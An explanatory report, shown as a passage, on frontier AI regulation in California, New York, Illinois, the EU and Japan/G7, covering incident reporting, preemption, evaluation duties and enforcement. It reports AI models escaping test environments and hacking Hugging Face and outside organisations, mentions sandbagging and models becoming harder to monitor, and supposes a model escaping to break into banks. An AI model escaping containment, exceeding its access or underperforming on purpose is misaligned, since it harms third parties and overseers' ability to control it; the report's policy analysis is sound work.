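1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's incident-reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require any report to California.
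2. A developer declares to the office that it intends to comply by following the designated document.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the incident-reporting section, as far as it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it breaks California law.
5. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, which it must do once the document no longer qualifies.

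The fourth step lets California penalise a large developer for ignoring federal guidance, which is normally only advice, once the state has designated that guidance and the developer has opted in. California could therefore make a voluntary federal standard enforceable without action by Congress. The developer would still have to produce the framework, transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use that California requires.

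There is no public sign that anyone has used the route. In August 2026, Cal OES's guide to its reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, named no designated federal document. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department would be an obvious candidate, but the act is still a bill.

New York copied the route with one change: a developer that uses it must send the state a copy of each incident report when it files the report federally. Illinois extended the route to its whole act, so a single federal regime could replace the framework, the reports and the audit. But the federal document must itself require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The state's emergency management agency must designate at least one such document, which it cannot sensibly do until a suitable one exists.

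### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directs the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also directs the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and make states that have them ineligible for some broadband funding.

Federal law normally overrides, or preempts, state law only through an act of Congress or a rule that an agency makes under one. The order is neither. JD Supra notes that it does not preempt any state law, and that challenging one would require further agency action or a court case. Lawsuits and funding conditions pressure a state, but a developer must still obey the state's law unless a court blocks it or the legislature repeals it.

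A challenger could argue in a federal lawsuit that a state law burdens interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves largely to Congress. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pork sales that mainly affected farmers in other states. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, a limit that MultiState thinks may help it withstand legal challenges. California's SB 53 has no such limit, so it may be somewhat more vulnerable. But a developer that offers its model to Californians would struggle to argue that California has no legitimate interest in the model's dangers.

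States kept legislating after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois and California both passed further laws in 2026.

### Preemption in the 2026 bills

Congress can preempt state laws, which the order could not do, and several of the year's proposals would. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft of June, would have preempted state laws "related to AI development" for three years. In return, the draft provided for semi-annual audits of four leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), but labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it. A safety group separately complained that the plan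 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, too, would limit state laws on the subjects it covers. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a text that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Because these proposals pair preemption with new federal duties, their supporters can present them as replacing state protection. How well they would replace it depends on their wording and timing.

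The phrase "related to AI development" plainly covers safety frameworks, but a court might have to decide whether it also covers whistleblower protections or an auditor's access to a company's records. Anthropic ran into this problem with its own draft bill, and conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Such loose wording could have removed protections that Anthropic had supported when it endorsed SB 53, although it said at the time that it would prefer federal rules.

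SB 53's own clause overriding local law is drafted more narrowly. It displaces only rules that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025 specifically to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A similar federal clause would replace the three states' frontier laws and leave their other AI laws in place.

If a federal law cancelled state duties the day it was enacted but its own reporting system took a year to build, developers would have no binding duty to report incidents during that year. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal counterpart takes effect.

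### Fifty sets of rules, or one?

The usual argument for preemption is that a company cannot reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules for one model. Because companies release models nationwide, any state can in effect regulate the whole product, and the strictest state may end up setting policy for the others. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as adding to an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws.

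But very few of those laws concern frontier safety, and those few are nearly alike. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three acts "substantially harmonized" and thinks they already amount to a national standard in practice. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) likewise finds them very similar, apart from the Illinois audit. Developers can hardly avoid these three states, which together make up about 40% of the US AI market by lawmakers' estimate, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

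The texts of the three acts mostly support the reply. One framework could satisfy all three states if it were detailed enough for New York, which requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. One transparency report would also be enough if its risk summaries were in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires. Where deadlines differ, a company can meet the shortest one. The acts do not appear to force a developer to break one state's law to obey another's, so the fragmentation here consists of duplication and minor differences.

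The figure of fifty makes more sense for AI law in general, since states also regulate chatbots, synthetic media and much else. A company that sells many AI products may well struggle to comply with all of those laws. That is a reason to harmonise them, but it doesn't show that three similar acts on catastrophic risk are unworkable.

The worry about a patchwork of state laws is more convincing as a prediction. Each state's attorney general enforces that state's act, and the duties in all three acts apply in addition to those under other laws. One failure to follow a framework could therefore lead to three lawsuits and, once the Illinois framework duty starts, up to $3 million in penalties, even for a first violation in each state. Courts in different states may also interpret the same words differently.

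The definitions may soon change. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The act requires the department to consider federal and international thresholds but does not mention those of other states. If California's legislature changed its compute threshold and New York and Illinois kept theirs, a model could be a frontier model in some states but not others.

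## What must developers evaluate under the EU AI Act?

Unlike the three American states, the European Union requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, even if the developers' own frameworks do not promise it. This duty took effect in August 2025 under the AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A voluntary code of practice provides most of the evaluation method that the Act does not specify. Each developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk, which the AI Office can challenge.

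The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems. The rules for general-purpose models apply whatever people use the models for, and put the heaviest duties on models with systemic risk. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, and are covered whatever model they run on. A company that trained a frontier model and also sold a recruitment tool would have to follow both sets of rules, testing the model for risks such as help with cyberattacks and checking the tool for accuracy and for bias in its data. Nearly everything frontier developers call safety evaluation falls under the rules for general-purpose models.

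### Which models the duty covers

Article 51 sets the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The provider, the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will.

Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so this notice can be due long before the model is finished. If a company decided on 1 March 2027 to carry out a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training lasted until the summer.

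A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. This power will probably matter more over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

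These rules don't apply to most businesses that adapt someone else's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The four duties in Article 55

Providers of models with systemic risk must:

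- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

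These duties bind every such provider, whether or not it has signed the code. The wording is broad, and the requirement to use standardised protocols took effect well before the International Network had finished its first guidance. The phrase "state of the art" lets the testing standard change as new models appear, without an amendment to the law. As a result, a test that satisfies the law one year may not do so the next, and each company has to work out for itself when that has happened.

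### From framework to model report

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to reduce that uncertainty. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a developer takes a model through six steps.

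1. The developer writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess and limit risk and at which points in a model's development it will run lighter tests. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
2. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.
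3. It evaluates the model and combines the results with other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. Evaluators must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. They must also guard against "sandbagging", where a model does badly on purpose.
4. It judges whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with tiers that it defined beforehand, leaving a safety margin for error.
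5. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or better security and assesses the model again. Until the risk is acceptable, it may not go ahead with the release.
6. It gives the AI Office a model report by the day of release, with the test results and the reasons for going ahead. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days over the full one.

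Developers have the most freedom in judging whether a model's risks are acceptable. Suppose one company defines three tiers for hacking: finding known flaws, breaking into a small and poorly defended network, and breaking into a hardened one. A model that reaches the middle tier would need stronger safeguards before release. A second company could put the same performance in its lowest tier and release the model with fewer safeguards. The code requires measurable tiers that refer to capabilities, and at least one must be above what the model can already do. Beyond that, the code does not specify the level of any tier.

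The AI Office can object to a badly placed tier, but perhaps only after the model is in use, because the full report may arrive on release day or later. Like California, the EU therefore does not approve models before release. It does receive much fuller information than the public summaries that the American states require, and it has the power to act on that information. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

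### Outside evaluators

The code normally requires independent external evaluation in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, the developer must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

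How often developers can use a failed search for evaluators as an excuse depends on who counts as qualified, which the AI Office has begun to define. In July 2026 it presented a proposal for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should know the risk in question, be skilled at testing models, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked the AI Office to clarify several points, including how to score financial independence, and the office says its views may change. So far, the scores are non-binding guidance.

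Evaluators paid by developers may be lenient, which is also a worry with the Illinois audit and Anthropic's draft bill. But if the AI Office judges independence very strictly, few evaluators may qualify, and more developers could truthfully say they found none. Public funding for evaluators would ease this problem, but the code does not provide it.

Testing also continues after release. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe.

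### Incident deadlines

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
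| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to people's health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If it discovered on 1 March 2027 that its model had broken into another company's servers, the first report would be due by 6 March.

The second row also covers the theft of a model's weights before anyone has come to harm, which the American state laws leave out.

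### Who signed, and what the others must show

Most of the leading Western developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the whole code when the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign any part of the code, and the large Chinese developers were not on the list.

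Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 still requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the code. It also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects companies to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way.

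xAI therefore needs another way to satisfy the transparency and copyright rules, though it has promised as much on safety as Anthropic or Google. Meta has to show in its own way that it complies with the rules in all three areas.

### High-risk systems and the late standards

The second track covers high-risk uses of AI. Those listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting CVs, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and the safety of critical infrastructure. Before selling a system for such a use, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.

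For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. An outside body takes part in some cases, notably for biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied harmonised standards. AI inside a product that already needs safety certification, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing procedure.

Harmonised standards are supposed to make the check predictable. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard can set out how to choose and measure it. A provider that follows the standard then gets a presumption of compliance, which the Code of Practice cannot provide. International standards might also let one assessment serve several jurisdictions.

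CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together on AI, are writing these standards. The Commission wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and in October 2025 they shortened their procedures to try to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, so companies faced a legal duty without the guidance on how to comply that the standards were supposed to provide.

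The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal made the length of the delay depend on whether the standards and assessment bodies were ready. The final law uses fixed dates instead. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that most high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, these delays are 16 and 12 months, and the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

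Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the standards are delayed again, the rules will take effect before the standards are ready. Member states are also late in setting up enforcement. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

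The Omnibus did not postpone the AI Act's duties for developers of models with systemic risk.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has powers of roughly increasing severity. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access for that purpose. Article 93 lets it require a company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

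WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, far more than the American states' penalties. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to requests for information or for refusing access.

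The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered security, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties.

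### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

Two incidents in summer 2026 are the first serious test of these powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the incidents. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. But Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were in a better position to know. If they are right, the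 reporting worked at least to the extent that the EU learned of the incidents before the public did.

When asked about the incidents in September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents before.

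In October, the AI Office sent formal requests to both companies after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the companies had to list every instance in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

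Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers have argued that this puts them outside the AI Office's authority. Bloomberg's sources disagreed, saying the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

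Both sides can cite the text. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But the exclusion for activity before release is explicit, and a court may be reluctant to fine a company under a general duty for conduct that another article exempts. Much could depend on whether the models involved were already on sale. If they were, the exclusion would be harder to invoke, whatever the purpose of the test.

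If the lawyers are right, a developer would have to report on a model's tendency to escape after releasing it, but the Act might not cover an actual escape during testing, even one that harmed people. That would be a large gap, because companies usually run their most dangerous tests before release, with safeguards off.

### Has the AI Office evaluated any models?

The AI Office has prepared to test models, but there is little public evidence that it has used its power to compel an evaluation. A spokesperson said in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that it had not yet forced either company to hand over a model.

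In May 2026 OpenAI voluntarily offered to let the Commission examine a new model with strong hacking abilities. By then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to its models (Landauro, 2026, *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*, Reuters). Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, if it needed it, once the AI Office's powers began (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

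In 2025 the Commission also invited bids worth about €9 million in total for outside help with modelling and evaluating systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It needs the help because its own evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

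### Too heavy, too vague or too weak?

Companies began complaining about the rules before they applied. When Meta rejected the code in July 2025, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed the safety chapter but called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. The same month, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. Some developers have also launched products later in Europe than elsewhere. The US government opposes international rules on similar grounds.

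The Commission first answered that there would be no pause. Within five months it proposed one for high-risk systems, in effect conceding that companies could not reasonably comply without standards. It has not changed its position on frontier models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen replied that this kind of regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. That may be true of customers deciding whether to adopt AI, but it doesn't answer Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty.

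The better answer to Kaplan is the code itself, which gives dates, names risks and describes methods, whereas Article 55 has only a few lines. The code is still vague mostly on the hardest question, which is how much risk is too much. The Commission could set common thresholds, but the evidence for them would be weak, and a badly chosen number is difficult to remove from law. Letting developers set their own thresholds seems defensible for now, provided somebody competent checks them.

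Some critics want the rules enforced more strictly. In November 2026, Pour Demain and two other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results, and to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. Their point about verification is strong, because a request for information can reveal only what a company measured and concluded. If the company's evaluators failed to draw out a dangerous ability, its honest answers will repeat that mistake, and the AI Office would have to test the model itself to discover it.

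## What have Japan and the G7 built?

Japan and the other G7 countries rely even more than the EU on what developers report about themselves. Their main achievement is the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct and a questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow it. Nobody tests a model to check the answers. Japan also has an AI law without penalties and an AI Safety Institute that writes guidance and tests some models. In November 2026, a Japanese government working group proposed binding duties for providers of highly capable AI, partly because some companies had not cooperated with voluntary inquiries.

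### Is there a Japanese-led G7 testing project?

Japan's contribution to the G7's work on AI safety evaluation is the Hiroshima Process and the expertise of its AI Safety Institute. There is no public record of Japan announcing a G7 evaluation project in 2026 with an operator, a budget and a start date.

Jiji Press' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026) reports that Satsuki Katayama, Japan's financial services minister, said in July that the G7 would discuss standards on AI security and defence. She was concerned that an advanced model might find so many weaknesses in banks' systems that the banks would have to decide which to fix first. Criteria for that decision would help defend the systems, but they would not measure what a model can do.

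Japan has a large testing project of its own, outside the G7. On 14 October the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), the AI developer Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet announced plans to put an "active evaluation platform" into use. 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026) reports that most safety tests use a fixed set of questions, so a developer who trains a model on those questions can get a high score without making the model safer. To avoid this, NICT's platform automatically writes new risky questions and judges the answers.

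Two parts exist as prototypes. WISDOM-AR tests whether a model gives discriminatory or offensive answers or helps with crime. In one demonstration, it prompted a publicly available model to write a deceptive email in the name of an invented authority. The model wrote the email, and WISDOM-AR flagged the danger of financial loss. WISDOM-CE compares a model's answers with large numbers of web pages, and it detected that a foreign model had contradicted the well-known plot of the folk tale *Momotaro*.

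The communications ministry has requested about ¥46 billion for the platform in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027, but the government has not yet settled the budget. Sakura hopes to begin operating the platform that year and is considering using it to test the Japanese and foreign models that Sakura hosts. The partners have not said which models they will test, how often, or how much they will publish. The prototypes also cover different risks from most frontier testing, so CAISI or the AI Office could consider a model dangerous even if it did well on NICT's platform.

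### The Hiroshima code of conduct

Japan started the Hiroshima Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7. That October, G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI (ITU-AJ, 2025). In a March 2026 message, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi described the result as the first international norms for generative AI.

The code lists eleven actions for developers. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The code recommends combining internal tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming (adversarial testing). The risks it lists include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. Other actions cover monitoring after release, public reporting, information sharing, security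 and technical standards.

All of this is voluntary. The code has no compute threshold, no required test and no level of risk at which a developer must stop. Two companies can follow it while running different tests and drawing different conclusions from the results. That flexibility made it easier for governments with very different laws to agree on the code, but it also limits what an outsider can learn from a company's promise to follow it.

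### What a company reports, and who checks

The reporting framework, which formally began in February 2025, is supposed to make such promises easier to compare. A company fills in a questionnaire about its practices and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. The original version covered seven areas:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and protecting information;
- transparency about advanced systems;
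- governance and incident management;
- marking and tracing AI-generated content;
- research on safety and social risks;
- wider benefits to people and society.

On evaluation, the questionnaire asks how the company classifies risks, how it tests whether a system is ready to move beyond development, what measurements it uses, and how outsiders can report vulnerabilities.

Suppose a developer answers that its own red team attacks every major model before release, that outside specialists test for biological and cyber risks, and that a committee of executives reviews the results. A reader would learn which risks the company says it tests for and who makes the decision, but not any model's score, how many attempts the testers made, or whether the committee had ever delayed a release. The answer would be true even if the outside specialists had only two days with the model and its safeguards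 were switched on. The rules allow an answer this brief, though a careful company could add these details or link to a system card.

*G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) explains that the framework gathers voluntary self-reports in a form that readers can compare. No authority repeats the tests that developers report. A researcher could see that one developer describes outside testing in detail while another barely mentions it, but would need other evidence to judge whether the first developer's tests were any good.

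The OECD published answers from 19 organisations in April 2025, and version 2.0 had answers from 31 in October 2026. Seven were Japanese both times, so the net increase came entirely from organisations outside Japan. These totals are a poor measure of frontier model coverage, because companies well behind the frontier can also take part.

Governments have a separate Friends Group, which listed 69 countries and the EU as members in August 2026. Members support the spirit of the Hiroshima Process but are not required to make their companies report. The group may help spread the code to countries without an AI safety law, though it can do little about a company that declines to report.

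### From Evian to the October statement

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, three years after the Hiroshima Process began and more than a year after its reporting framework started. They promised closer ties on AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, iTnews reported. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued the same month, uses the same term for organisations that get early access to models.

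The British access dispute in October showed how much foreign testers depend on Washington's goodwill. An agreed G7 scheme with public criteria could make access more predictable for testers in America's allies. But early access for a bank or an electricity company is different from early access for an evaluator. The bank wants to find holes in its own network, and may have neither the skills nor the permission to test the model for biological risks. The discussion at Evian imposed no testing duty on developers.

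Takaichi called for dealing with risks appropriately and building a "trustworthy" framework at the leaders' working lunch on AI, according to *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The G7's digital ministers discussed the subject again online on 20 October. France chaired the meeting, and the United States took part. The meeting produced a chair's statement, which binds neither governments nor companies. 春夏冬 reports that the chair divided the dangers of frontier models into two groups. The first was cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second was deliberate misuse, for cyberattacks or for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

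Ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before and during a model's release. The Hiroshima code had already used almost the same words in 2023. The chair went further on cooperation between governments, stating that G7 members need coordinated and converging approaches to understanding risks and incidents and sharing information about them. Convergence is a modest goal, since members could keep their own laws and still bring their incident forms or definitions closer together.

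The chair proposed using existing work instead of creating a new agency, and named four sources of it:

- the International Network of national institutes;
- international and European standards bodies, especially ISO/IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC;
- the OECD's working party on AI governance;
- the Hiroshima reporting framework.

Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily.

Ministers also considered a dedicated high-level group but did not decide to create one. The G7 already has four separate channels for problems of this kind: a digital and technology group, a group of cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and financial supervisors, and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group under the foreign ministries. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into banks in several countries, all four might start work on the same incident, and a high-level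 group could connect them. As described, the group would coordinate governments but not test models.

Takaichi again called for cooperation at a French-hosted meeting on AI security on 9 November and said that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026)). The published list of signatories to the Paris Declaration includes Japan, but Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that she had not signed the meeting's final document.

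### A law that advises

At home, Japan began with a similarly light approach. Parliament passed its AI law on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The law provided for a national AI plan and created a strategy headquarters. The prime minister heads the headquarters, which includes every cabinet minister.

Two articles of Japan's AI law matter most to developers, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Article 7 calls on businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Under Article 16, the government collects information about AI, analyses cases in which misuse or improper methods have harmed people's rights, and then offers businesses guidance and advice. Neither article carries a penalty or requires developers to evaluate their models.

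Article 16 also has a timing problem. Some members of the government's working group pointed out that it presupposes that someone's rights have already been infringed, and they questioned whether officials could use it to demand a report when harm was only likely. If the government learned that a newly released model could break into hospital networks, it might not be able to use Article 16 to demand a report before anyone was harmed, which would be the best time to ask questions.

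The AI Basic Plan, which the government adopted in December 2025, directs public policy and puts no safety duties on developers. The government published a draft revision six months later because the technology had changed so quickly. According to Japan Herald, the government used the draft to draw attention to cyberattacks using AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and to support technology for detecting AI-generated content. It planned to seek cabinet approval after a public consultation.

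### What Japan's AI Safety Institute does

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. It studies evaluation standards and methods and works with institutes abroad. Twelve ministries and five public research and technology organisations take part (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

Its red-teaming guide, first published in September 2024, advises developers and providers who want to test their defences from an attacker's point of view. The March 2025 revision includes a worked example of testing a system that looks up documents before answering, from writing the attack scenarios to the final report. 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*, notes that this example involves text, so a team testing attacks through images or sound would need additional methods.

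The institute is also developing Japanese benchmarks in a project called JAI-Trust. Its eight groups cover bias, risks from conversation with AI, misinformation, field-specific problems, attempts to bypass safeguards, information leaks, agents and security. Local tests are useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Japanese, and a test translated from English can miss prejudices or frauds particular to Japan.

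J-AISI has also tested models itself. In one evaluation of models' ability to develop attack code, the downloadable model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. The institute described the ability of the downloadable models as "limited". It signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026. These may give it a better basis for future testing, although no Japanese law requires either company to submit a model.

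On 8 and 9 October 2026, thirty researchers and engineers from the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop. The Japanese side presented JAI-Trust, and the Korean side presented red-teaming with images, sound and other kinds of input. Both institutes need tests that work outside English, so they can gain a lot from comparing methods. So far they have mostly exchanged knowledge and have not published a joint testing plan. Their stated aim was to prepare for continued information sharing.

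In December 2025 a committee of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed that developers around the world should commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them (自由民主党's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025)). The committee wanted J-AISI's staff to grow from 30 to 60 as a first step. Takaichi has told ministers to aim for about 200, comparable to Britain's institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. These figures suggest that J-AISI was still far from routinely testing models before deployment.

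### The proposal for binding duties

The government's seven-member working group, led by the law professor George Shishido, started reviewing the AI law on 28 October 2026. On 18 November the group presented an outline of proposed changes to the law, which 日本時事新聞 reported the next day. The outline does not include a date for submitting a bill to parliament.

Under the proposal, providers of sufficiently capable AI would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer government requests for information. The government could recommend or order further measures, and J-AISI would get a larger role. The group limited the duties to risks that existing law does not handle, mainly misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism with weapons of mass destruction or explosives, and unexpected behaviour that could cause serious disruption.

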